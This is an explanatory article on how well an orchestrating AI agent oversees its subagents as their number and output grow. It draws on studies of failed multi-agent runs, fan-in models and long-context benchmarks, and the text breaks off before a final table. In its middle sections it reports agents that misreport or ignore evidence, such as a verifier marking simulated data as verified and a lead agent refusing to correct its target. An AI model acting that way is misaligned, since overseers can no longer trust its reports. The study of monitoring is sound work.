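# How many agents an orchestrating AI agent can oversee before its oversight degrades

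## What an orchestrator oversees and how its oversight can fail

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, reads their results and decides what to do next. Orchestrators and subagents normally run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such teams do research, write software and review legal documents. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe this layout as a hub with spokes. They warn that the orchestrator's weaknesses can limit the whole system, because the subagents generally cannot see the full task.

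Part of an orchestrator's job is oversight, which means noticing when a subagent's work or behaviour is wrong and responding in a way that removes the fault. It is not yet known how many subagents one orchestrator can oversee before it starts to miss faults. No published experiment seems to have added subagents step by step while measuring the share of faults the orchestrator catches. The evidence comes from research on related questions, and understanding it requires some vocabulary.

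### Tokens, tools and context

Language models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's current leading models and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

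A model's context load is the number of tokens in its context at a given step. Performance can decline well before the load reaches the context window's limit. Willison's *Subagents* notes that benchmarks often report better results below 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the decline as gradual, with models staying capable at long contexts but retrieving information from them less precisely.

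A model becomes an agent when software lets it use tools in a loop. In the cycle described in *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons about what to do and calls a tool, for example to open a file or search the web. The software adds the tool's output to the context, where the model reads it before its next step. These outputs accumulate in the context. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated programming session, the user's request takes up 45 tokens, while one source file takes up 2,400 and the output of one test run 1,200. When the context nears its limit, the software can use compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary so that work can continue. *SemaClaw* points out that compaction errors are silent. If the summary drops a constraint, later steps build on the omission, and the original text is no longer in the context to correct it.

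Subagents also save space, because each has its own context. In the simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, and the files never enter the main agent's context.

### Assigning, reading and accepting

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* shows the working cycle in a real product. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In early versions, the lead gave vaguer instructions. On one question about the semiconductor shortage, a subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. When the subagents return their findings, the lead either commissions more work or accepts what it has. In the version described, the lead waits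 for the whole batch and cannot steer subagents while they run, so it can learn of problems only from what they return.

Designers choose how much of a subagent's work returns to the orchestrator. To see how much that can be, suppose a company asks an orchestrator to check its accounts for the year. The orchestrator assigns five subagents, one each for sales invoices, supplier payments, payroll, bank statements, and loans and equipment. Its standing instructions and tool descriptions take 8,000 tokens (the simulated session above starts with 7,850), the company's request and the plan take 1,000, and each assignment takes 200. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Assume that each subagent here produces a 40,000-token trace, which is the full step-by-step record of its work, and a 1,500-token report.

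| What enters the orchestrator's context | Short reports | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tools | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Request and plan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five assignments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What the five subagents return | 7,500 | 200,000 |
| Total | 17,500 | 210,000 |

The short reports come to about 19 pages and the traces to about 500. In general, with *n* subagents that each return *r* tokens, the load is 9,000 + *n*(200 + *r*). A window of one million tokens can hold up to 24 full traces or 582 short reports. Real traces can be much longer. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) puts the logs of current agents on demanding benchmarks at hundreds of thousands of tokens. Only three traces of 300,000 tokens each would fit in the window.

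Full traces sometimes enter the orchestrator's context by accident. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session with four subagents in which the orchestrator suggested checking on the others. The tool it used pulled in one subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a later check did the same. The text then stayed there for every later turn. One such accident in the accounts job would raise the load from 17,500 tokens to 57,500.

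### Three ways oversight fails

An anomaly is anything in a subagent's report, actions or tool output that departs from the task, the facts or the rules and should prompt a check. For example, suppose the accounts show payments to a supplier that a bookkeeper invented, and the payments go to the same bank account as the bookkeeper's salary. The supplier subagent reads the account number on an invoice, and the payroll subagent reads it on a payslip. Neither entry looks odd on its own.

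Evidence that workers have read may never reach the orchestrator. For example, one worker may report that every payment matches an invoice, and another that every salary matches a contract. Both reports are true, but neither includes account numbers, so the orchestrator can't check whether a payment and a salary went to the same account. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They planted 73 conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks, giving the same figure, such as a year's revenue, one value in some folders and another value elsewhere. In one arrangement, worker agents read separate parts of the documents and the lead agent saw only what they sent. Across three models with two runs each, the workers collectively read both values in 68.7% of cases, but the lead received both in only 24.4%.

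An orchestrator can also receive evidence and fail to notice what it shows. Both account numbers are in its context, in different reports, but it never connects them. In the same experiment, leads flagged 72.2% of conflicts when one worker supplied both values and 17.1% when the values came from different workers. There were only about 35 cases split between workers, and assignment to the two groups was not random. But a single agent working alone flagged 33.3% of the one-worker cases and 28.6% of the split cases, so the split cases do not look much harder in themselves. Perhaps a worker holding both values had often already pointed out the conflict, so the lead only had to pass it on.

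*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trace contained text that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, the text was in some agent's input (not necessarily the orchestrator's), but no agent ever mentioned it.

Finally, the orchestrator may notice the anomaly but do nothing effective about it. For example, it might ask the supplier subagent to confirm the payment, be told that there is a valid invoice, and approve the accounts. In 19 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence but carried on unchanged. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically,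 the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

That result overstates the problem because the sample contains only failed runs, which excludes any run that a good response rescued. The annotations also came from a language model, and the researchers had no human annotations of the same fields to compare them with. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another study of failed runs, also counted lesser errors and found that agents later repaired 205 of the 331 errors that were not critical to the outcome.

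*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) uses the term "detection without consequence" for warnings that change nothing, and gives an example from a security incident. The lead agent had isolated the wrong machine. An analyst agent had a record that identified the right one and asked which machine the lead had acted on. The lead refused to change its target. The analyst then entered the wrong machine in its own final form, although its written account named the right one.

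Oversight removes a fault only if the evidence arrives, the orchestrator notices it and the response works, so the three rates multiply. If each rate is 80%, the orchestrator removes about half of all faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the first two rates. The lead agent received both conflicting values in 24.4% of cases and flagged about 54% of the conflicts it received, which matches the measured detection rate of 13.2%.

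Short reports and full traces can therefore fail in different ways. A 1,500-token report may well leave out the account number, while the traces include it among 200,000 tokens of other material. *TRAJDEBUG* had seven models look for the critical error in failed runs, and their average accuracy fell as the runs grew longer. Longer runs also contained more minor errors that could confuse the search, so length may not be the only cause.

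### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Measuring how well an orchestrator notices anomalies requires both its detection rate, the share of real anomalies it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags. Neither rate is useful alone, because an orchestrator could detect every anomaly by flagging every report or avoid all false alarms by flagging none.

Suppose an orchestrator reviews 100 reports, 2 of them faulty, and flags 80% of the faulty reports and 5% of the sound ones. On average, it will raise 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real alerts and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false ones, so about one alert in four is real. Most alerts are false because sound reports outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1.

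With *p* for the share of reports that are faulty, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Raising detection to 100% increases the share of alerts that are correct only from 25% to 29%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% increases it to 62%. At the original rates, an orchestrator that answers every alert by reading the subagent's 40,000-token trace reads 260,000 tokens per 100 reports, about 196,000 of them from sound work. A high false alarm rate adds to the context load that makes the next anomaly harder to see. It also gives the orchestrator a reason to discount its alerts, since three in four are false.

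### Why success at the task is a poor guide

Most tests of agent teams record whether the team got the right result. According to Anthropic, checking outcomes is practical because agents that start from the same point can take different valid routes, so there is often no fixed list of correct steps to check against. But the result can be a misleading measure of oversight, since a team can succeed despite poor oversight or fail despite good oversight.

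When subagents are reliable, a high success rate can hide poor oversight. If each of the five reports in the accounts job has a 2% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, then 90% of jobs contain no faults. An orchestrator that accepts every report unread therefore still succeeds 90% of the time. One that catches and repairs 80% of faults succeeds 98% of the time, a difference of only eight percentage points.

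A team can also reach the right answer by a faulty process. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a rule that two reports copied from one news-agency story count as a single source. A team that counts them as two has broken the rule even if its conclusion is correct, so the paper looks for violations in successful runs as well as failed ones. *MASIF* (2026) also looks for errors that did not decide the outcome. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent System Operations* that an agent can complete the build of a program that is still full of bugs.

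A run can fail without the overseer being at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* scanned one set of 58 failed runs and found that 26 included a crash in which the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator's request. Overall scores can also combine a gain with a loss. Zhang and colleagues found that when a system delegated work instead of using a single agent, the share of conflicts for which it had read both values rose from 50.2% to 68.7%, but the share it detected fell from 16.2% to 13.2%. A test that measured only how much relevant material the agents found would have counted delegation as an improvement.

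### What can grow

There may be more than one limit on how many agents an orchestrator can oversee, because three quantities can grow and each may set its own.

The number of subagents is the obvious factor in how well an orchestrator can oversee them. Mathematical models focus on a related quantity, fan-in, which is the number of reports that one agent reads and combines. Writers on management have long debated the human version, the span of control. More subagents mean more alerts, even if the orchestrator's judgement does not change. If an orchestrator wrongly flags 5% of sound reports and its errors are independent, it has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a batch of five sound reports and a 64% chance in a batch of twenty.

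Each subagent can return more text even when the number of subagents stays fixed. If five subagents each return a 40,000-token trace instead of a 1,500-token report, the span of control is still five, but the orchestrator reads about 27 times as much returned text.

Dependence between the subagents' tasks is harder to count. If the five parts of the accounts were unrelated, the orchestrator could judge each report by itself. But the bookkeeper's fraud shows only when the orchestrator compares two reports, and five reports make 10 pairs, while twenty make 190. Anthropic considered work with many dependencies between agents a poor fit for its multi-agent design. In the session that Garg describes, one subagent ran a command that affected all the shared files while others were still writing to them. Nothing broke, but a report on that subagent's own task would have given little hint of the danger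 to the others' work.

An orchestrator might therefore cope with thirty subagents that check unrelated invoices but fail with three whose ledgers have to agree. Practitioners' rules of thumb vary accordingly. Garg prefers two to four subagents at a time and treats five as a sign that some tasks belong together, but warns that these thresholds suited one kind of work and one model. Anthropic's instructions to its lead agent allow more than ten for complex research. Neither figure is based on a count of the faults that orchestrators missed.

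## Mathematical models of how many agents one orchestrator can take

Mathematical models derive the number of agents one orchestrator can handle from assumptions about how much an agent can read, how much information a message loses and how often a reader makes mistakes. Most of these models score a team by its correct answers, so their results apply only indirectly to how well an orchestrator notices faults.

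### How many reports fit in one context

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, start from the context window. In the layout they call a star, *N* agents each send a report of *m* tokens to one central reader. If the reader's window holds *W* tokens, it can read every report only when

*Nm* ≤ *W*.

The largest possible fan-in is therefore *W*/*m*, rounded down. With a window of one million tokens, an orchestrator can read 500 reports of 2,000 tokens or 20 reports of 50,000 tokens. Spending more does not raise this limit. Once the window is full, extra money can make each agent stronger or each report longer, but longer reports lower the limit.

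*W* should be the usable part of the orchestrator's context window. Liu and colleagues advise designers to subtract the standing instructions and tool descriptions, then check the effective window in the deployed system. A designer who expects performance to decline above 200,000 tokens might set *W* at 200,000 or lower.

| Usable window (tokens) | Reports of 2,000 tokens | Reports of 50,000 tokens |
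|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 1 |

The inequality marks the point beyond which an orchestrator cannot read all its reports, but it does not measure how well the orchestrator reads them. An orchestrator with 400 short reports in a million-token window satisfies the inequality even if it misses most of the faults in them, so the number of agents it can oversee may be far below *W*/*m*.

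A tree avoids the ceiling by adding layers. Each intermediate agent reads *b* reports and sends one upward, so the condition becomes *bm* ≤ *W* at each agent, and *L* layers connect *b*^*L* workers to the top. With a usable window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 2,000 tokens, two layers with *b* = 100 reach 10,000 workers. Those workers write 20 million tokens of reports, and the top agent reads 200,000 tokens of summaries, or 1% as much.

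### Signals that grow or fade between layers

Whether a tree works depends on what information that compression preserves. Liu and colleagues model the problem as a vote. Every worker answers the same yes-or-no question, and each intermediate agent passes up the majority of the answers it receives. They measure an agent's accuracy by its bias *μ*. The agent is right with probability (1 + *μ*)/2, so *μ* is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

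Messages lose information, which weakens the vote. A bias of *μ* shrinks to *γμ* on its way to the next agent, where *γ* is at most 1 and rises with the length of the message. The vote is also weaker because agents tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are copies of one AI model. In the mathematical model, all the agents in a group give the same answer, right or wrong, with probability *ρ*, and otherwise they err independently.

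When the bias is small, one layer multiplies it by approximately

*α* = *γ*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*f*),

where *f* is the gain from an independent majority vote. For an odd group size *b*, *f* = *b* × C(*b* − 1, (*b* − 1)/2) / 2^(*b* − 1), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If *α* is above 1, a weak signal grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If *α* is 1 or less, the signal fades, and a deep enough tree does no better than a coin.

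With groups of five and *γ* = 0.6, meaning that one message in five arrives reversed, the gain *f* is 5 × 6/16 = 1.875. If the agents err independently (*ρ* = 0), then *α* = 0.6 × 1.875 = 1.125, and a tree with workers that are right 52.5% of the time can rise towards 85% accuracy. If the agents share half their errors in the model's sense (*ρ* = 0.5), then *α* = 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.875) ≈ 0.86, and the same tree's accuracy falls towards 50%. The change from rising to falling accuracy occurs at *ρ* ≈ 0.24.

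Liu and colleagues simulated this case with 50,000 trials per point, at depths of 10 and 30 layers, and the results matched their equations. The simulation drew its votes from the same assumptions as the theorem, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show how language models behave. These depths are also far greater than those used in practice. Ten layers in groups of five would need almost ten million workers and, according to the mathematical model's recursion, would raise accuracy only from 52.5% to about 58%.

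The recursion is informative about small trees with good workers. Suppose 25 workers are each right 90% of the time and report through two layers of five, with *γ* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.5. Accuracy falls to about 81% after the first layer and 75% after the second. The final answer is less accurate than a single worker's because lost messages and shared errors outweigh the benefit of the vote.

Shared errors also limit how much a star gains from extra reports. Liu and colleagues show that when agents estimate the same number and their messages lose no information, averaging *N* estimates leaves (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N* of a single agent's mean squared error. With *ρ* = 0.2, five agents leave 36% of the error, twenty leave 24% and 500 leave just over 20%, so the gains nearly run out long before the reports fill a million-token window.

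Majority voting is a poor model of oversight, though, because an orchestrator usually gives its subagents different tasks, and an anomaly may appear in only one report. If only one of five subagents sees the problem, the other four outvote it. Liu and colleagues describe their model as a way to find the binding constraint and caution that it does not faithfully simulate real agent systems.

The vote also does not capture anomalies that show only when someone compares two reports, such as the account number shared by a supplier and a bookkeeper. Suppose 20 workers report through four intermediate agents, five to each. An intermediate agent sees both reports in full for 40 of the 190 possible pairs. For the other 150, only the orchestrator can compare the two reports, and it sees only summaries. If each summary has a 50% chance of keeping the account number, independently of the other, the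 orchestrator receives both numbers in 25% of cases. A tree can put more agents under one orchestrator, but it can also remove evidence the orchestrator needs to oversee them.

### When accuracy falls before the window is full

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, replace the hard limit with a gradual one. Their task is a chain of *L* steps, such as entering *L* transactions in a ledger one by one while keeping a running balance. A single agent keeps everything it has read, so its context load at step *t* is *c*₀ + *kt*, where *c*₀ is the length of the task statement and *k* is the number of tokens each step adds. The context degradation curve gives the failure rate per step at each load.

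The alternative is a chain of agents. Each agent starts with a fresh context that contains the task statement and a summary of *s* tokens from its predecessor. Its load stays low, but the summary may omit something that a later step needs. The resulting drop in reliability is the handoff loss *h*, which Anchan and Sen call the "handoff tax".

Logarithms make it possible to add up losses over many steps. A step with failure rate *ε* has a loss of *g* = −ln(1 − *ε*). If steps fail independently at a given load and every step must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−total loss). For small failure rates, *g* and *ε* are almost equal, so each handoff with a loss of 0.02 lowers the chance of success by about 2%.

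Suppose the curve is a straight line, *g* = *g*₀ + *λc*, so that each extra token adds the same small loss *λ*. At step *t* the single agent carries *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* more tokens than a fresh agent would, and pays *λ* for each. If every step after the first goes to a fresh agent, summing these extra losses and subtracting the *L* − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of the chain:

*D*(*L*) = (*L* − 1)(*λkL*/2 − *λs* − *h*).

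The chain wins when *D*(*L*) is positive, and the first length at which that happens is the crossover depth

*L*\* = floor(2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*)) + 1,

where floor means rounding down and the result is never less than 2. A steep curve or long steps bring the crossover forward, while costly handoffs delay it.

For their example ledger, Anchan and Sen chose plausible values: a 1,000-token task statement, 400 tokens per transaction, 300-token summaries, *g*₀ = 0.002, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02. Then *λk* = 0.002 and *λs* = 0.0015, which gives 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5. Therefore *L*\* = 22, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions by itself.

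The two designs perform equally well at the crossover, but both may already be performing badly. At 21 transactions the single agent succeeds 54.4% of the time and the chain 53.8%. At 22 the figures are 51.7% and 52.2%. On a ledger of 100 transactions the single agent almost never succeeds, while the chain succeeds about 5% of the time. The chain would do better with fewer handoffs. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is roughly √(2*h*/(*λk*)), which is 4.5 here, and giving each agent five transactions raises the chain's success rate on the 100-transaction ledger to about 16%.

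An orchestrator that reads reports one after another accumulates context in the same way as this chain, although the chain has no orchestrator and *L* counts steps rather than subagents. Anchan and Sen make a similar point about tasks with many independent branches. They argue that the benefit comes from clearing the context between branches, and that a single agent that did so would gain it too. If each step consisted of reading a 2,000-token report and everything else stayed the same, *λk* would be 0.01 and the crossover would come at the fifth report. This calculation uses invented parameters and assumes that judging a report is like entering a transaction, but it shows that report length can matter as much as the number of reports.

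### Measurements on one small model

Anchan and Sen first measured a degradation curve in a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters. They gave it 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, at five context loads from 107 to about 63,000 tokens, using irrelevant prose without digits as filler. Each prompt began with an instruction to finish the response with a line giving the answer in a fixed form, and ended with the problem.

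The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every load, but the model omitted the required answer line more often as the load grew. It left the line out of none of its responses at the lowest load, 6.5% at 32,000 tokens and 25.5% at 63,000. In 47 of the 51 responses without the line at the highest load, the number was still correct.

This matters for oversight because an orchestrator's instructions about what to check often come at the start of its context, and the reports accumulate after them. An orchestrator could stop following the instruction to look for faults while still being able to recognize them. Anchan and Sen expect repeating the instruction beside the question to help, but they did not test this. Their filler text was also irrelevant to the task, whereas an orchestrator's context is full of material it may need.

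In the pilot, the crossover also depends strongly on the definition of failure. If only wrong numbers count as failures, the curve is flat within the precision of the test, so clearing the context would bring no measurable gain. If missing answer lines count too, failures rise sharply somewhere past 27,000 tokens, although the data show only roughly where the rise begins. With steps of 2,000 tokens, the crossover on this second curve comes at 20 steps if the handoff loss is 0.02 and at 26 if it is 0.05, compared with five steps on the invented curve in the example ledger.

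The second experiment used the same model on computer-generated ledgers with a starting balance of 50,000. Each transaction was about 400 tokens long. Some transactions reversed an earlier one or released an amount held three to twelve steps before, giving only its identifier, so the model had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both designs processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

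The single agent's failure rate rose steeply as its context load increased. Anchan and Sen graded each step on whether it changed the balance by the right amount, so an error carried over from an earlier balance did not normally count again.

| Context load (tokens) | Steps that failed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% |
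| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% |

Some of the rise has other causes. The model reasoned longer as its context grew, and 5.1% of the single agent's calls hit the 512-token output limit, compared with 0.13% in the chain. Percentage fees also failed whenever the balance was already wrong. With both kinds of failure removed, the rate still rose from 2.1% at the lowest load to 59.9% at the highest.

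By the fan-in formula, the model's full window of 131,072 tokens has room for 65 reports of 2,000 tokens. Given these rates, a designer who wanted a failure rate of about 10% or less per step would have to keep the load near 8,000 tokens, or four reports.

Anchan and Sen estimated the handoff loss by running the same five transactions twice, once from the full history and once from a note. Steps that followed the history failed 5.2% of the time, against 2.0% for steps that followed a note, because the history put more text in the context. After correcting for this difference in load, they estimated a loss of 0.036 per handoff, including the risk that a note misstated the balance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18. They then used the curve and the loss to predict how often each design would get every transaction right, apart from the fees, and pass on the balance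 unchanged.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions were all within nine percentage points of the results and correctly identified the better design each time. The chain also produced the exact final balance more often than the other design, in 64% of ledgers versus 49% at 20 transactions, and in 10% versus none at 100. The prediction used no results from the chain's runs on these ledgers, but Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all runs were complete. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledger had 20 transactions, so the experiment shows which design does better on long ledgers but doesn't test where the crossover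 occurs.

The figure of 10 also comes from one small model, set to low reasoning effort, on one kind of task. Under the theory, a model with a flatter curve should cross over later, so the figure is weak evidence about today's leading models.

Neither experiment included planted anomalies for the model to find, but the fee transactions show what happens to an uncaught error. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so a wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. In the chain, the failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although each agent's context stayed short. Those later fees failed in 3 of 55 cases when the preceding balance was correct and in 283 of 340 when it was wrong. The notes carried wrong balances forward as accurately as correct ones, and a fresh agent had little to check them against. Clearing the context made individual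 steps more reliable but discarded most of the evidence that could have exposed an old mistake.

### Theorems that favour a single central reader

Other theorists have proved that delegation cannot help. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that sees the full context *C* with one that sees only messages *M* made from it. If *Y* is the correct answer, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

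*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a text can lose information about the answer but cannot create any.

The same holds for error rates. An agent with the full context could write the same messages itself and apply any method that predicts the answer from them, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than that of an agent that sees only the messages.

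Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. As Anchan and Sen describe the result, a network of agents that receives no new outside information can never beat an ideal central decision-maker with access to the same information. A second theorem shows that, under a standard scoring rule, the loss from communication equals the information about the answer that the full history contains and the message leaves out. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which a centre with unlimited context is never worse than a tree.

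These theorems do not contradict the case for delegation, because they assume a central agent with abilities that real models lack. Tran and Kiela assume "perfect context utilization", and Ao and colleagues place no capacity limit on the central agent. In the crossover formula, both assumptions correspond to a flat degradation curve. As *λ* approaches zero, *L*\* grows without bound, and every handoff is a pure loss. If the curve rises, the central agent still has more information but may use it less well. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on the amount of text in its context.

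Tran and Kiela tested both sides of this condition. They gave single agents and five multi-agent designs equal budgets of reasoning tokens on questions that require several facts in succession. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct across four models and two sets of questions, and the best multi-agent design averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, they averaged 42.6% and 42.3% respectively. The single agent did clearly worse only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

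Tran and Kiela then damaged the context of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compared the single agent with a chain of agents. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal. When they added irrelevant sentences on related topics, the single agent's lead shrank but remained. Because they set the level of damage themselves, the experiment does not show how much damage an agent's own growing context would do.

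An orchestrator must choose between reading full traces and short reports, as in the example of the company accounts. The theorems show what information the reports can lose, and the degradation curve shows how far performance can fall when the orchestrator reads full traces, but neither shows how these losses compare for a particular orchestrator.

### Errors that get past a central hub

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, directly models how errors are caught. In the model, each of *n* agents works on its own subtask and makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The team fails if at least one error reaches the final result. Without a check, the team's failure rate is at most *n* times that of one agent.

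Now add a central hub that sees every agent's output and catches a share *d* of the errors. An error survives only if an agent makes it and the hub misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*,

and its failure rate is at most *n*(1 − *d*) times that of one agent. In Banu's example, three programming agents each have an error rate of 10%. Without a reviewer, the team fails 27.1% of the time. A reviewer that catches half the errors reduces this to about 14.3%.

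Banu argues that the hub can catch errors by comparing the outputs with one another and with the original task, which requires no extra messages because the hub receives the outputs anyway. The hub still has to read the outputs and notice what is wrong. In the due-diligence experiment by Zhang and colleagues, systems that delegated work detected only 13.2% of the planted conflicts. If a hub caught errors at that rate, the bound for five agents would fall only from 5 to about 4.3. Those conflicts were in the source documents, however, so the rate for workers' own errors could differ. Banu notes that errors grew less under a hub in experiments by Kim and colleagues, as predicted, but warns against using their figures to estimate *d*.

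The theorem assumes that *d* is about the same for every subtask. Using it to compare teams of different sizes also requires assuming that *d* stays the same as the team grows. If more agents mean more text for the hub to read, a degradation curve like the one measured on the ledgers is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

As an illustration, let the detection rate fall by two percentage points with each added agent, so that *d* = 0.9 − 0.02*n*. The hub catches 80% of errors with five agents and 50% with twenty. These numbers are invented. With an error rate of 10% per agent, the results are:

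| | 5 agents | 20 agents, constant detection | 20 agents, falling detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Errors made, on average | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors that survive, on average | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one survives | 9.6% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

With the falling detection rate, four times as many agents leave ten times as many undetected errors, compared with four times as many if the rate were constant. Past a certain number of agents, adding more also reduces the number of errors the hub catches. Under the same assumption, thirty agents would make three errors on average and the hub would catch 0.9 of them, whereas it catches one with twenty agents.

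The decline could also be steeper. If the hub's ability to notice faults fell at the same rate as the ability to enter transactions did in the ledger experiment, the hub would detect about 89% of faults with five reports of 2,000 tokens each, and 29% with twenty. The average number of surviving errors would rise from about 0.06 to 1.4. Nobody has shown that the two abilities decline together, and a stronger model's performance might barely decline over this range.

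The comparison also depends on what the additional agents do. The table assumes that each new agent brings a new subtask with the same 10% error rate. If twenty agents instead share the work that five did, each has a smaller part and may make fewer errors. Suppose the error rate per agent falls to 2.5%, so the team still makes 0.5 errors on average. Because the detection rate in the table falls as agents are added, an average of 0.25 errors go undetected instead of 0.1. Smaller tasks prevent many of the additional undetected errors, but the hub's weaker attention still more than doubles their number compared with five agents.

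The calculation leaves out false alarms. Banu assumes that the hub never rejects sound work, and Anchan and Sen assume that a verifier never turns a correct result into a wrong one. If the hub in the table also flagged 5% of sound reports, about 64% of its alerts would be real with five agents. With twenty agents and the same false alarm rate, the share would drop to 53% because the hub detects fewer of the real errors.

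## Tests of what models notice as their context grows

How many reports an orchestrator can read well depends on how steeply its accuracy falls as its context fills. The ledger experiment measured this for one small model and one kind of task, but long-context tests cover far more models. In most of them, researchers give a model a long text and a question, then measure how its score changes as the text grows. Tests of whether a model notices an error that nobody mentioned are much closer to an orchestrator's job than tests of whether it can look up a fact on request.

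### Finding a fact

The oldest design is the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) expands this into 13 tasks. In a simple item, one sentence among many pages of essays gives a "magic number" for a keyword, and the model has to return the number. Harder items contain several such sentences, or require the model to track a value as it passes from one variable to another. All the models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all could find a single needle, but only about half performed satisfactorily on the full set of tasks at 32,000 tokens.

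Needles are easy to find partly because the question repeats their words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues removed this repetition in *NoLiMa* (2025). In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored in short texts.

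Anomalies seldom share words with an orchestrator's instructions either. For example, a company's request for a report on possible fraud in its accounts has no words in common with a bank account number that appears on both an invoice and a payslip. *NoLiMa* is therefore a better guide to oversight than *RULER*, although its question still specifies the one thing to look for.

### Combining facts from the whole text

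Catching the bookkeeper's fraud also requires putting two facts together. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests a demanding version of this skill, with questions whose answers depend on the whole text. In one kind of question, the model receives a long list of short messages and has to determine, for example, whether spam or ordinary messages are more common. The messages are unlabelled, so the model must classify each one and keep count. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50%.

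More recent scores come from GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. The context contains a long list of links between points with meaningless names. In the "parents" version, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) version, the model starts from one point and lists those it can reach in a set number of steps, so what it looks up next depends on what it found in the step before.

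GraphWalks scores answers by F1, which combines two rates. If *D* is the share of correct points that the model lists and *P* is the share of listed points that are correct, then

F1 = 2*DP*/(*D* + *P*).

In terms of oversight, *D* is the detection rate and *P* is the share of alerts that are real. The website Agentpedia gives these BFS scores, out of 100, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5:

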